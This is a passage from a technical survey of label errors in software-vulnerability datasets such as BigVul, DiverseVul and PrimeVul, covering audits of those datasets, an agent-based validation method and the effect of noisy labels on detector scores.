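| Devign, Risse and colleagues | 50 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Devign, Croft and colleagues | 14 | 36% | 21% | 43% |
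| DiverseVul, Risse and colleagues | 35 | 3% | 66% | 31% |

(The teams use different names for the last two causes. Risse and colleagues equate their "structural changes" with the "irrelevant" changes of the other audit, but the definitions fit better the other way round, and the table follows the definitions.)

Some of these shares rest on very few functions; the 43% for Devign is six out of 14. The DiverseVul row is more informative. Only one of its 35 wrong labels came from a commit that wasn't a security fix, probably because Chen and colleagues started from security issue trackers and discarded links to commits described in the discussion as having introduced the flaw. Yet more than a third of the labels were wrong or undecided. Better ways of finding fixing commits can't remove these errors, because they come from treating everything inside the commit alike.

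### What the audits measured

Five groups have checked "vulnerable" labels in these datasets. The table shows what each group examined and what it accepted as a correct label.

| Audit | Functions checked | A vulnerable label is correct if | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 per dataset, two reviewers | the changed lines are relevant to the reported flaw; callers of a flawed function and unclear cases also pass | Juliet 100%, Devign 80%, BigVul 54%, D2A 29% |
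| Chen and colleagues | 50 from DiverseVul, 50 from three older datasets | the flaw is in this function and not spread over several | DiverseVul 60%, CVEfixes 52%, CrossVul 48%, BigVul 25% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 per dataset or labelling rule, majority of three reviewers | same criterion as Chen's team | SVEN 94%, PrimeVul 86% and 92%, Devign 24% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 per dataset, two reviewers | this function is the source of a vulnerability that the commit repairs | DiverseVul 65%, Devign 47%, BigVul 39% |
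| Zhang and Chen | all 35,849 in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul | running the code exposes a defect caused by this function, even if it isn't the reported one | PrimeVul 92%, DiverseVul 56%, BigVul 40% |

The last row counts only the functions that the test confirmed, so the true shares could be higher. The 25% for BigVul in the second row is even less certain because it seems to rest on only 32 functions, eight of them correctly labelled. The 50 functions in the sample came from three overlapping datasets, and only those counts fit the published percentages.

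Even so, a large share of the "vulnerable" labels that the labelling rule produces in BigVul and DiverseVul are wrong under every criterion tried so far.

### How Devign can be 80%, 47% and 24% accurate

Three audits of Devign reached very different results. Ding's team used the copy in CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 69–88%, 38–57% and 14–37%, don't overlap.

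The 80% has to be higher because of the criterion. Risse and colleagues suggest that it is higher partly because it covers all functions, including the non-vulnerable ones, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

Most of the difference comes from judging whether the commit fixes a security flaw at all. Croft's team compared the changed lines with the description of the fix and didn't ask whether an attacker could exploit anything. They rejected five of their 70 functions (7%) because the commit had been misidentified. Risse's team rejected 27 of 100 for the same reason. Ding's team judged 58% of their sample irrelevant to security, mostly because of the commit and sometimes because of an unrelated edit. A lenient reviewer might well have accepted two of the commits Ding's team rejected, whose messages were about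 instrumenting memory management and removing leak-checking code.

The teams also differ on whether a function can be labelled vulnerable because it calls a flawed one. In FFmpeg, the function `wma_decode_init` calls `init_vlc`, which had a flaw. Under Croft's criterion, the caller can be labelled vulnerable too, whereas the other two teams count only the function that contained the flaw.

A third disagreement concerns flaws that involve several functions. For example, an attacker could tie up a QEMU server by making it receive messages repeatedly. The fix changed `qio_channel_websock_encode`, a function that only shifts some values. Ding's team rejected the label "vulnerable" for this function because it is not a security risk by itself. Flaws spread over several functions account for 18% of their Devign sample. Croft's team would generally accept such labels, and they also counted a label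 as correct whenever they couldn't decide.

The three figures measure different things. The 47% is probably the most useful for sending a developer to the function that needs repair, because the 80% includes callers that don't need repair themselves and the 24% leaves out flaws that a developer would want to know about.

### How often auditors agree

Audits are only as good as the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers often disagree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

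κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "vulnerable". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Risse's two reviewers initially agreed on 82% of cases and would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so their kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Croft's reviewers reached 0.627.

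Both figures come from colleagues applying one agreed criterion. Zhang and Chen also compared the two teams, which was possible because all 70 BigVul functions in the older audit are among the 100 in the newer one. The teams agreed on 54 of the 70 (a kappa of 0.55) and reached opposite verdicts on the other 16, nearly a quarter, after each team had discussed its internal disagreements.

If different reviewers audit two datasets and score one at 60% and the other at 65%, the gap doesn't show that the second is labelled more accurately, because reviewers disagree about labels. The gap between BigVul and SVEN is far too large to come from such disagreements.

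### Flawed functions with a non-vulnerable label

All five audits checked only vulnerable labels. Errors on the other side are harder to count, because somebody has to find the flaw first.

Many wrongly labelled functions contain latent vulnerabilities. Suppose a file contains functions A and B, both flawed, and in 2018 a developer repairs A. The dataset takes the file from that commit and labels B non-vulnerable because the commit did not change it. In 2021 someone reports the flaw in B, which shows that the label was wrong.

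A dataset may record a flawed function as safe if another security fix changes the same file before the flaw is fixed. Flaws stay in code long enough for this to happen often. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel lasted, using fixes whose messages name the commit that introduced the flaw. Fewer than 3% were fixed within a month, about 68% lasted more than a year, and 28% lasted more than five years.

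Researchers can recover some of these functions. The V-SZZ algorithm traces the lines that a fix changed back through the project's history to the commit that first wrote them. The versions of the function between that commit and the fix probably all contain the flaw. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) applied this method to BigVul and Devign. A manual check of 140 functions that the method had identified as vulnerable found that nine (6.4%) were not, a much lower error rate than for the original vulnerable labels in either dataset. But the method needs a known fix, so it can't find flaws that nobody has reported yet.

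No one knows how many latent vulnerabilities remain. In an earlier study, Croft and colleagues found at least twice as many latent vulnerabilities as known ones in the dataset they examined. If 1% of the functions labelled non-vulnerable in Zhang and Chen's merged dataset had a latent vulnerability, about 5,200 functions would be mislabelled, a third of the number known to be vulnerable.

Functions can also be mislabelled when a large project maintains several versions at once. Developers copy fixes from one branch to another, often in a merge commit that doesn't mention security. Croft and colleagues found that Devign's builders had recognized some fixes on one branch but missed them on another, so the same flawed function appears in the dataset as both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) reduce this problem in their dataset, VulSpot, by detecting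 copies of Linux fixes on the kernel's older branches and dropping them when the main version is available.

A repaired function may still be vulnerable even though it is labelled non-vulnerable. One variant of VulSpot pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions, and about 9% of those repaired versions later needed another change to fix a different CVE. Some of the later flaws may have arisen only after the first repair, through changes elsewhere in the program.

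The rule can also conflict with common sense about which function is vulnerable. In Heimdal, software for logging in to networks, the fix for CVE-2021-44758 corrects a check in one function, but the crash it prevents happens in another function, which the commit doesn't change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) gives this as an example of a fix whose effect lies outside the changed code. The rule labels the first function vulnerable and the second non-vulnerable, though the opposite would also be defensible. Risse and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which the repair and the damage were in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied.

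### Identical functions with opposite labels

When two identical functions have opposite labels, at least one label is usually wrong, and a program can find such pairs without expert help. Zhang and Chen removed comments and spacing differences from the functions in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and looked for matches. Of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.49%) also appeared with a non-vulnerable label.

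In 2,210 of these cases, the conflicting labels came from different datasets. BigVul alone contains few contradictions, since Croft and colleagues found that 99.9% of its entries had no exact copy with the opposite label. Merging the datasets reveals more. That makes sense if the datasets draw on different commits, because a function that one commit repaired may be left unchanged by another commit that repairs code near it.

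Whitespace changes also cause wrong labels. If a commit only reformats a function, the rule labels the old version vulnerable and the new one non-vulnerable, although the code is the same. VulSpot, which covers 21 programming languages, has 4,682 entries whose copies had different labels. Ouchebara and Dupont trace most of them to fixes that developers later reversed and to vulnerable functions copied elsewhere before the fix.

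Identical functions can have opposite labels without either label being wrong. In Juliet, a collection of synthetic programs, a quarter of the entries have a copy with the opposite label. Many are small helper functions that write to a buffer without checking its size. One test program passes them harmless values and another passes dangerous ones, so the same function is labelled safe in the first and vulnerable in the second. In real code, too, the right label may depend on the surrounding program.

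Counting conflicts also misses most errors. Two of the three wrongly labelled zstd functions could remain undetected in BigVul if it contained no matching copy with a different label.

### Labels from a static analyser

D2A labelled functions using warnings from Infer, a static analyser, rather than by whether a commit changed them. It ran Infer on six open-source projects before and after each of thousands of commits. If a warning disappeared after a commit that looked like a bug fix, D2A labelled the function with the warning as vulnerable. It took its non-vulnerable examples from the remaining warnings.

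The analyser points to a suspected flaw, so a function isn't labelled vulnerable just because a developer reformatted it. Croft and colleagues found no labelling errors in D2A caused by unrelated edits or by changes that accommodate a fix.

Only 20 of the 70 D2A labels checked in the audit were correct, its worst result. Most of the commits weren't security fixes. The software that selected them often misclassified commits based on words in their messages, for example by treating any mention of "memory" as a sign of a memory-safety problem. Most of the warnings were also false, and a false warning can disappear just because someone rewrote the line. Infer puts more than 97% of the warnings in D2A in its least reliable class.

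D2A also has more contradictory labels than the other datasets. About 47% of its entries have an exact copy with the opposite label. Infer may give the same warning about the same function at many commits, but the function is labelled vulnerable only at the commit that edits the flagged lines.

### Stricter rules and graded labels

PrimeVul also takes its labels from commits that fix vulnerabilities, but it includes far fewer of them. Ding and colleagues collected commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, leaving out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then applied two labelling rules.

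A function passes OneFunc if the commit changed no other function, which rules out callers and nearby functions tidied up in the same commit. It passes NVDCheck if the NVD's description points to it by naming the function or its file. A function needs to pass only one of these rules. If no function in a commit passes either, Ding and colleagues leave out the whole commit.

In samples of 50, OneFunc's labels were 86% correct and NVDCheck's were 92% correct. OneFunc is less accurate because a commit that changes one function may be unrelated to security or may fix only part of a larger flaw. Both results come from the team that designed the rules, but a later test by Zhang and Chen gave a similar result, confirming 92% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels and rejecting 1.4%.

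These rules leave PrimeVul with fewer examples. It has 6,968 vulnerable functions from four datasets, while DiverseVul alone has 18,945. Many of the excluded functions had wrong labels, but many others were real vulnerabilities. The zstd commit fails both rules, since it changes four functions and the CVE description names neither a function nor a file. PrimeVul therefore excludes the one vulnerable function along with the three that would have been labelled wrongly. It probably also contains too high a share of simple flaws, since a vulnerability whose fix changes five functions rarely gets in.

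VulSpot handles the same trade-off by grading labels. Ouchebara and Dupont give a label high confidence if the commit changes only one function or the CVE description names the function. Confidence is medium if the commit changes several files and the function is the only one changed in its file. It is low if several functions in the file changed and the commit message names this one. Other changed functions in such files are never labelled vulnerable. For C and C++, 81% of the vulnerable labels have high confidence, 17% medium and 3% low.

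Users can then decide how much doubt to accept. The high group uses nearly the same tests as PrimeVul, so its accuracy may be similar, but nobody has yet audited the groups by hand. The grades only rank the groups, and the number of errors in each is unknown.

Another approach uses a language model to filter out functions in each commit that don't seem to belong to the fix. Ouchebara and Dupont cite label accuracies of 90.6% for CleanVul and 94% for TitanVul, two datasets made this way. They object that such checks are expensive and can give different results when repeated.

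### Checking a label by running the code

All the methods described so far infer a flaw from text. Zhang and Chen's method, VulValidate, tries to trigger the flaw instead. A language-model agent (Claude Opus 5.0 in their study) rebuilds the old program, attacks it and records what happens. The zstd commit shows how these steps fit together.

1. **Rebuild the program.** The agent finds the fixing commit and takes the version just before it as the vulnerable one. It also compares the function in the dataset with the one in the project. This matters because some entries are incomplete. One BigVul entry has 23 lines of a function that is really 129 lines long, and the invalid memory access is in the missing part.

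2. **Plan the attack.** The agent writes down what it thinks is wrong, what an attacker would have to control, how to reach the function, and how to tell whether the attack worked. For zstd, the plan was to call the library's normal compression function with an output buffer that was too small. AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, would detect the stray write. If the agent can't build the whole project, it may compile just the function and the code it depends on.

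3. **Look for an input that triggers the flaw.** This took three rounds for zstd. In the first, the sanitizer did report an invalid write, but the agent's own test code had made it, so the result was worthless. In the second, the agent tried 40 kinds of input at 19 compression levels to find a buffer size that would fill up at just the right moment. The third round used an input designed to make the library write one more byte at that size.

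4. **Run the same input before and after the fix.** The old version of zstd wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and the sanitizer traced the write to `ZSTD_buildCTable`. The repaired version returned an error saying that the buffer was too small.

5. **Save everything and repeat the test.** The agent packages the code, inputs and logs, then runs the test again in a fresh environment. The zstd result came out the same.

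6. **Decide on the label.** There are four possible outcomes: the test confirms the label, the evidence supports correcting it, the agent attacked the function but couldn't decide, or it never got a usable measurement.

After a failed attack, the agent can correct a label only if it passes seven checks and gives a reason from the source code why the function isn't at fault. It must show that the test ran properly and executed both the function and the disputed line. The function must be complete, the input must target the suspected flaw, and the detection tool must be able to detect it. The agent must also record how widely it searched. The three other zstd functions met these conditions. One of them appeared in the sanitizer's report because it calls `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but its own changed line ran three times in each version without causing a fault.

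The audit covered every function labelled vulnerable in the three datasets, although its count for PrimeVul is 6,004, while Ding and colleagues report 6,968.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Label corrected | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
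| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |

An estimated 40% of BigVul's labels are correct if none of the unresolved functions are truly vulnerable, and 57% if all of them are. The estimate for DiverseVul is much less certain, ranging from 56% to 89%, because the agent left almost a third of that dataset's functions unresolved.

Two of the researchers reviewed 581 decisions without knowing what the agent had concluded. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. If these rates hold for the rest, about 1,900 of the 20,510 confirmations lack proper support. In one such case, the program failed before the disputed input reached the labelled function. The reviewers had helped write the criteria. The agent also went through each function only once, so it is unclear how many decisions would change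 on a second run.

Comparing the agent's decisions with earlier audits is a more independent check. On the BigVul functions that both reached a decision on, the agent agreed with Risse's team 77% of the time (κ = 0.55), the same rate as between the two human teams. On DiverseVul, the agent and Risse's team agreed 78% of the time (κ = 0.50). The agent agreed less often with Croft's team on BigVul, at 68% (κ = 0.36).

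Most of the disagreements with Risse's team come from VulValidate's criterion, which accepts any real defect that the function causes, even if it is unrelated to the CVE and no attacker could reach it. Some of the confirmed functions therefore have a bug that may not be a vulnerability by the field's usual definition. Of the 21 disagreements in BigVul, 17 are functions that the agent confirmed but the human reviewers considered secure. The reviewers placed the reported flaw in another function in seven of these cases, and decided in the other ten that the commit wasn't a security fix.

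The corrected labels may also be wrong, because they mean only that a serious attempt to trigger the suspected flaw failed for a good reason. The function may still have another flaw.

### Labelling commits instead of functions

Some models classify whole commits, for example to recognize those that fix a vulnerability, which avoids having to decide which function is at fault. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, reviewers checked 200 commits from datasets for this task. Labels were about 92% accurate in a dataset limited to ordinary commits and fixes linked to a CVE, and about 80% accurate when the dataset also included fixes without a CVE. Commit labels can be quite good when there is a public record to rely on, but silent fixes, which would add the most new examples, are also the hardest to label.

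Warning developers when a new commit introduces a vulnerability is a harder task. To label these commits, researchers have to find the fix and then trace it back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability, and an error at either step makes the label wrong. Tran and colleagues compared four ways of doing each step on OpenSSL and the Linux kernel.

Different methods of finding the commits that fix vulnerabilities barely agree on which commits those are. For OpenSSL, one automated method matched CVE records to commits with strict rules, and another used a language model on the same records. Both methods found 16 of the same commits, but another 113 were found only by the first and 145 only by the second. A simple keyword search returned 1,086 commits, 951 of which neither method had found.

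The method used to trace a fix back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability also affects the labels. For the fix to CVE-2024-4741, V-SZZ and the original SZZ algorithm identify different commits, because V-SZZ follows the lines back to where they first appeared and the original stops at the last edit. Depending on the combination of methods, the OpenSSL training data contained from 30 to 1,893 commits labelled as introducing a vulnerability.

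Tran and colleagues conclude that the best labelling method depends on the task. Tracing manually identified fixes with V-SZZ worked best for classifying and ranking commits, while combining strict rules with a language model worked best for locating the vulnerable lines. The differences were mostly small, and the classifiers performed poorly whichever labels they were trained on. For Linux, the test labels came from developers, who often name the faulty commit when they fix it. OpenSSL's developers don't do this, so its test labels came from V-SZZ, which gives models trained on V-SZZ labels an advantage.

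## What wrong labels do to training and to reported scores

Wrong labels in the training set lead a detector to learn the wrong pattern. They also distort its reported score when they appear in the test set, because a prediction that repeats a labeling error counts as correct and the right prediction counts as a mistake.

If a dataset labels functions as vulnerable when only the functions they call are flawed, a model trained on it learns to flag harmless callers. A random split also puts some of these mislabeled callers in the test set, where each one the model flags counts as a correct detection. The model's score therefore rises even though it has become worse at detecting vulnerabilities. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* calls testing on a held-out part of the training dataset "self-testing" and attributes inflated scores to it.

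In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2023) found that label errors lowered the F1 of mainstream models by an average of 20.7% in the worst case. Their two methods for removing errors improved performance by an average of 10.4%.

Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand, using first the original labels and then the corrected ones. Precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A, while recall didn't change significantly. (Their conclusion gives 65% as the largest change in performance, which doesn't match.)

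All these test functions were originally labelled vulnerable, so precision under the old labels could only be 100%. The corrected precision must therefore have been about 71%, 50% and 20%, while 80%, 54% and 29% of the labels in the same samples were correct. The functions that LineVul flagged were no more likely to be vulnerable than others with a vulnerable label. The small differences may be due to chance, with only 70 functions per dataset, but there is no sign that LineVul could distinguish real flaws from labelling errors.

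### Why random errors do less harm

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, distinguishes label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Let p be the probability that a function x is vulnerable. Let ρ₀ be the chance that a harmless function gets a vulnerable label, and ρ₁ the chance that a vulnerable one gets a non-vulnerable label. The probability that x has a vulnerable label is then

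q = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₀(1 − p) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p

A model trained on enough of these labels learns q instead of p. How much that matters depends on the type of noise:

- **Random noise** gives every label the same chance ε of being wrong, so q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below 1/2, q rises with p and crosses 1/2 at the same point. The model then ranks and classifies functions as it would have with clean labels, though it may need more examples. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) also puts the limit for two classes at 1/2.
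- **Class-dependent noise** has different values of ρ₀ and ρ₁, but each is the same for every function in its class. The ranking is still right as long as the two add up to less than 1, but the best threshold moves.
- **Feature-dependent noise** has error rates that vary with the code itself. If 80% of harmless callers get a vulnerable label, then p = 0 and q = 0.8 for such a caller. A model that has learned the labels perfectly will flag it, and more data of the same kind will only make the model more confident.

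Many of the errors in vulnerability datasets are probably feature-dependent, because they come from which functions developers edit alongside a fix.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, compared two kinds of artificial label noise. They trained models to identify which of 250 programming exercises a Java program solved, using a dataset of 75,000 programs. CodeBERT was 98.1% accurate with clean labels. When they replaced half the training labels with random wrong ones, it was still 96.1% accurate. When they changed 40% of the labels to the next exercise on the list, accuracy fell to 85.6%. An LSTM, a small network with no pretraining, dropped from 93.0% to about 56% in both cases.

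CodeBERT's tolerance of random noise doesn't carry over directly to vulnerability detection, which has only two classes. With 250 classes, random errors are spread over 249 wrong answers, so the right answer remains by far the most common. When there is only one wrong answer, every error goes to it, and labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that image classifiers can withstand even patterned noise as long as the correct label remains the most likely one by at least a small margin. The callers in the example above don't meet this condition, because the correct label isn't the most likely one for them.

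Random errors are also easier to spot. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks learn the correctly labelled images first when the noise is random. They take longer to learn the random errors because they must memorize each one separately. Feature-dependent errors form a pattern, which networks learn about as easily as correct labels. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found feature-dependent errors more harmful than class-dependent ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected labels from people for standard image datasets. The labellers' mistakes depended on the image, and models performed very differently with these mistakes than with artificial noise. A method that works well on artificial noise may therefore do little for a real vulnerability dataset.

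### Estimating LineVul's true precision on BigVul

We can use the counts from Zhang and Chen's audit to estimate how much of a reported score comes from repeating label errors. Zhang and Chen did not make the estimate below themselves.

On BigVul's original labels, LineVul's precision is 0.907. The audit reached a decision on 9,142 of the functions labelled vulnerable. It confirmed 4,412 of them (48.3%) and changed the other 4,730 to non-vulnerable. Suppose LineVul flags both groups equally often. Only 48.3% of its apparent successes are then real, and its precision is

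0.907 × 4,412 / 9,142 ≈ 0.44

Zhang and Chen kept the trained model as it was, tested it against corrected labels, and measured 0.467.

The two figures describe somewhat different sets of functions. The estimate assumes that the test set has the same mix of confirmed and changed labels as the whole audit, and that the undecided functions would split in the same proportions. The real test set excludes undecided functions, exact duplicates, unresolved conflicts, and entries whose text differs substantially from the project's code. Excluding only the undecided functions would lower the estimate to 0.43, and the other exclusions could move it either way. The small gap between 0.44 and 0.467 is therefore weak evidence that LineVul preferentially flags real flaws. The drop of more than 40 points from 0.907 is much more informative.

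AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.965 to 0.960. The relabelled functions are a small part of the large non-vulnerable class, so ranking them too high has little effect on the average.

### Five detectors on corrected labels

Zhang and Chen repeated the comparison with five detectors and two datasets. The table gives F1 in percent. "Relabelled" functions are those whose label the audit changed from vulnerable to non-vulnerable. The last two columns show scores with these functions removed from the test set.

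| Dataset | Model | Original labels in training and test | Original training, corrected test | Corrected training and test | Original training, no relabelled functions in test | Corrected training, no relabelled functions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 88.4 | 61.0 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 78.2 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 85.5 | 59.4 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| BigVul | DeepDFA | 67.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
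| BigVul | Devign | 27.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| BigVul | ReVeal | 33.4 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| DiverseVul | LineVul | 31.5 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| DiverseVul | DeepDFA | 19.3 | 13.1 | 22.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DiverseVul | Devign | 24.7 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| DiverseVul | ReVeal | 23.6 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

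Correcting the test labels lowers every score, by 4 to 27 points on BigVul and 5 to 9 on DiverseVul. The models with the highest original scores on BigVul lose the most. CodeT5 starts 21 points ahead of DeepDFA and ends slightly behind it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CodeT5, because Zhang and Chen used corrected labels to choose new thresholds for the three graph models on BigVul but kept the old thresholds for CodeT5 and LineVul. The graph models are also tested only on functions that have an available graph.

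Retraining on corrected labels improves F1 for four of the five models on each dataset, with the exceptions being ReVeal on BigVul and CodeT5 on DiverseVul. CodeT5 gains 9.5 points on BigVul, and DeepDFA gains 9.0 on DiverseVul. Part of DeepDFA's gain may come from a new threshold, since its recall falls from 61% to 30% while its precision rises from 7% to 18%. But its AUROC also rises from 0.74 to 0.80, so it seems to rank functions better too.

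The gain on BigVul depends on having the relabelled functions in the test set. Without them, retraining lowers F1 for CodeT5, LineVul and Devign, although it had appeared to help all three. Only DeepDFA still improves, and ReVeal does worse after retraining with or without those functions. On DiverseVul, where the audit changed a much smaller share of the labels, the four improvements remain.

LineVul's scores explain the reversal. For every 100 confirmed vulnerable functions in the BigVul test set, the original model found 82 and also flagged about 67 relabelled functions. The retrained model found only 66 of the confirmed functions but flagged only about 14 relabelled ones. Retraining therefore removed many false alarms but made the model miss more real flaws, and a test without the relabelled functions measures only the increase in missed flaws.

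Neither test is clearly the right one. A detector in real use will encounter harmless functions like the relabelled ones, which is a reason to include the relabelled functions in the test. But their new labels depend on the audit being right. The model may also have learned some peculiarity of these functions, such as the project they come from, instead of what makes them harmless.

Zhang and Chen trained each model only once per setting, so they don't know how much the scores vary between runs. Devign's changes on BigVul are less than a point in either direction and could easily be chance. Correcting the data also changed its size, its duplicates and the share of vulnerable functions, so the differences between the first and third score columns can't be attributed to the labels alone.

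Zhang and Chen also trained the five detectors on the corrected data from BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul combined. CodeT5 did best, with an F1 of 42.0%. It found 39.66% of the vulnerable functions, and 44.71% of its alarms were correct, which means about 49 false alarms for every 100 vulnerable functions. LineVul had the next-highest F1, at 25.1%. True precision could be somewhat higher, because the audit didn't check the functions originally labelled non-vulnerable, and some "false" alarms may be latent vulnerabilities.

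### Discarding suspect labels

If auditing every label is impractical, a program can look for the labels most likely to be wrong. Confident learning, for example, trains a model and compares its predicted probabilities with the recorded labels. It then removes examples that probably belong to the other class and trains a new model on the rest. A simpler method removes every example whose label differs from the model's prediction.

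Both methods worked well on artificial noise in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When 40% of the labels were moved to the next exercise, confident learning raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 94.3%, and the simple method raised it to 91.8%. TracIn, which looks for training examples that have an unusually strong influence on the model's answers for those same examples, did best at 97.1%.

Wang and colleagues then tested the methods on real errors, using 60 functions from Devign's training set that Croft and colleagues had audited. Eleven had wrong labels. With CodeBERT, confident learning found eight of these and wrongly flagged one other function. The simple method found nine but wrongly flagged four. TracIn found only six and wrongly flagged six, even when its expected number of errors was set close to the true number.

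Eight out of 11 is a respectable result, especially because confident learning assumes that label errors depend only on the true class, not on the code. But the sample is tiny, and Croft's criterion was lenient. A stricter audit would have found many more wrong labels among the same functions, and it's unclear how many of those the methods would catch. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the methods could find the errors, so their Devign result doesn't show that removing them improves a detector.

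Cleaning training labels may not help even when it removes real errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested this on a related task, predicting which of 870,514 apps Google would remove from its store. Three detection methods agreed on 7,598 suspect labels. Removing those apps from the training data lowered the AUROC by 0.0003. One method flagged about a third of all the apps, and removing them did more harm because they included the difficult cases that a model needs to learn the boundary between the classes. The test labels also remained uncorrected, so correct predictions could still lower an improved model's score.

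The loss of difficult cases could be worse in vulnerability detection, where a vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by one condition. One of the filters in *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* removes a supposed latent vulnerability if its vector is closer to the average non-vulnerable function than to the average vulnerable one. This filter could easily remove a real flaw in otherwise ordinary code.

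### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Noise-robust training keeps all the data but gives suspect examples less influence. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each passes the examples on which it has the smallest loss to the other, on the assumption that wrong labels produce large losses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, co-teaching raised the LSTM's accuracy by 21 points when half the labels were random. It added less than a point to CodeBERT's accuracy, even when 40% of the labels were moved to the next exercise, a case in which removing suspect labels had helped a lot.

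A more recent method, SPLVD, trains on easy examples first. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, define the difficulty of a function from the model's confidence and whether its prediction matches the label. Their formula simplifies to

difficulty = 1 − (probability the model gives to the recorded label)

SPLVD starts training on the easiest 10% of the functions. Before each later pass through the data, it recalculates the difficulties and raises the difficulty threshold, adding at most another 10% of the functions. F1 was 2.4 points higher on BigVul, 3.6 on Devign and 2.0 on ReVeal than when the same model was trained without this schedule.

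These gains are hard to interpret because the test labels come from the same datasets. On BigVul, SPLVD reaches 96.1% precision and 83.3% recall, but Zhang and Chen changed 43.4% of BigVul's vulnerable labels to non-vulnerable. If the same share of vulnerable labels in the test set is wrong, at least about a third of SPLVD's apparent true positives are wrong, even if all the vulnerable-labelled functions it missed were mislabelled. Its true precision could then be no higher than about 65%, unless some of the functions it flagged were vulnerable but labelled non-vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues did some cleaning before training, so the actual limit may be higher.

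Starting with easy examples, as SPLVD does, should help against random label errors, which are difficult to fit for a model that has learned the general pattern. But errors that follow a pattern can be easy to fit. If most functions that call flawed functions are wrongly labeled vulnerable, the model soon predicts that label for them with confidence, and SPLVD selects them early. Rare kinds of real flaw are difficult to fit, so they are selected later.

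### Positive-unlabelled learning

Because of latent vulnerabilities, positive-unlabelled learning trusts only the vulnerable labels. If only vulnerable functions can have such a label, then

P(labelled | x) = P(labelled | x, vulnerable) × P(vulnerable | x)

The first factor on the right is the chance that somebody has already found and recorded the flaw, given that there is one. If known flaws are a random sample of all flaws, this chance is the same for every vulnerable function. Calling it c gives

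P(labelled | x) = c P(vulnerable | x)

An ordinary classifier can learn the probability that a function is labeled vulnerable. Dividing its output by c, the share of vulnerabilities that are known, gives the probability that the function is vulnerable. If there are two latent vulnerabilities for every known one, c is 1/3, and a function with an output of 0.2 has a 60% chance of being vulnerable. Dividing by a constant changes how many functions exceed a given threshold, but not how they rank.

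*When Less is Enough* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector called PILOT. It computes a vector for each function and treats the unlabelled functions farthest from the known vulnerable ones as probably safe. It trains on these two groups, then gradually adds its own confident predictions as labels.

Wen and colleagues tested PILOT after hiding 70% of the vulnerable labels in each training set. Its F1 was 55.0% on Devign, 43.8% on ReVeal and 29.6% on BigVul, while the best of four other positive-unlabelled methods reached 52.2%, 25.4% and 10.6%. PILOT's advantage is large on the two unbalanced datasets, ReVeal and BigVul. On Devign, where almost half the functions are labelled vulnerable, flagging every function would give an F1 of about 63%, which is higher than PILOT's.

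Wen and colleagues chose the 30% at random, so their experiment doesn't test whether known flaws are a random sample. They defend that assumption by arguing that the vulnerabilities programmers notice usually don't depend on how the code is represented.

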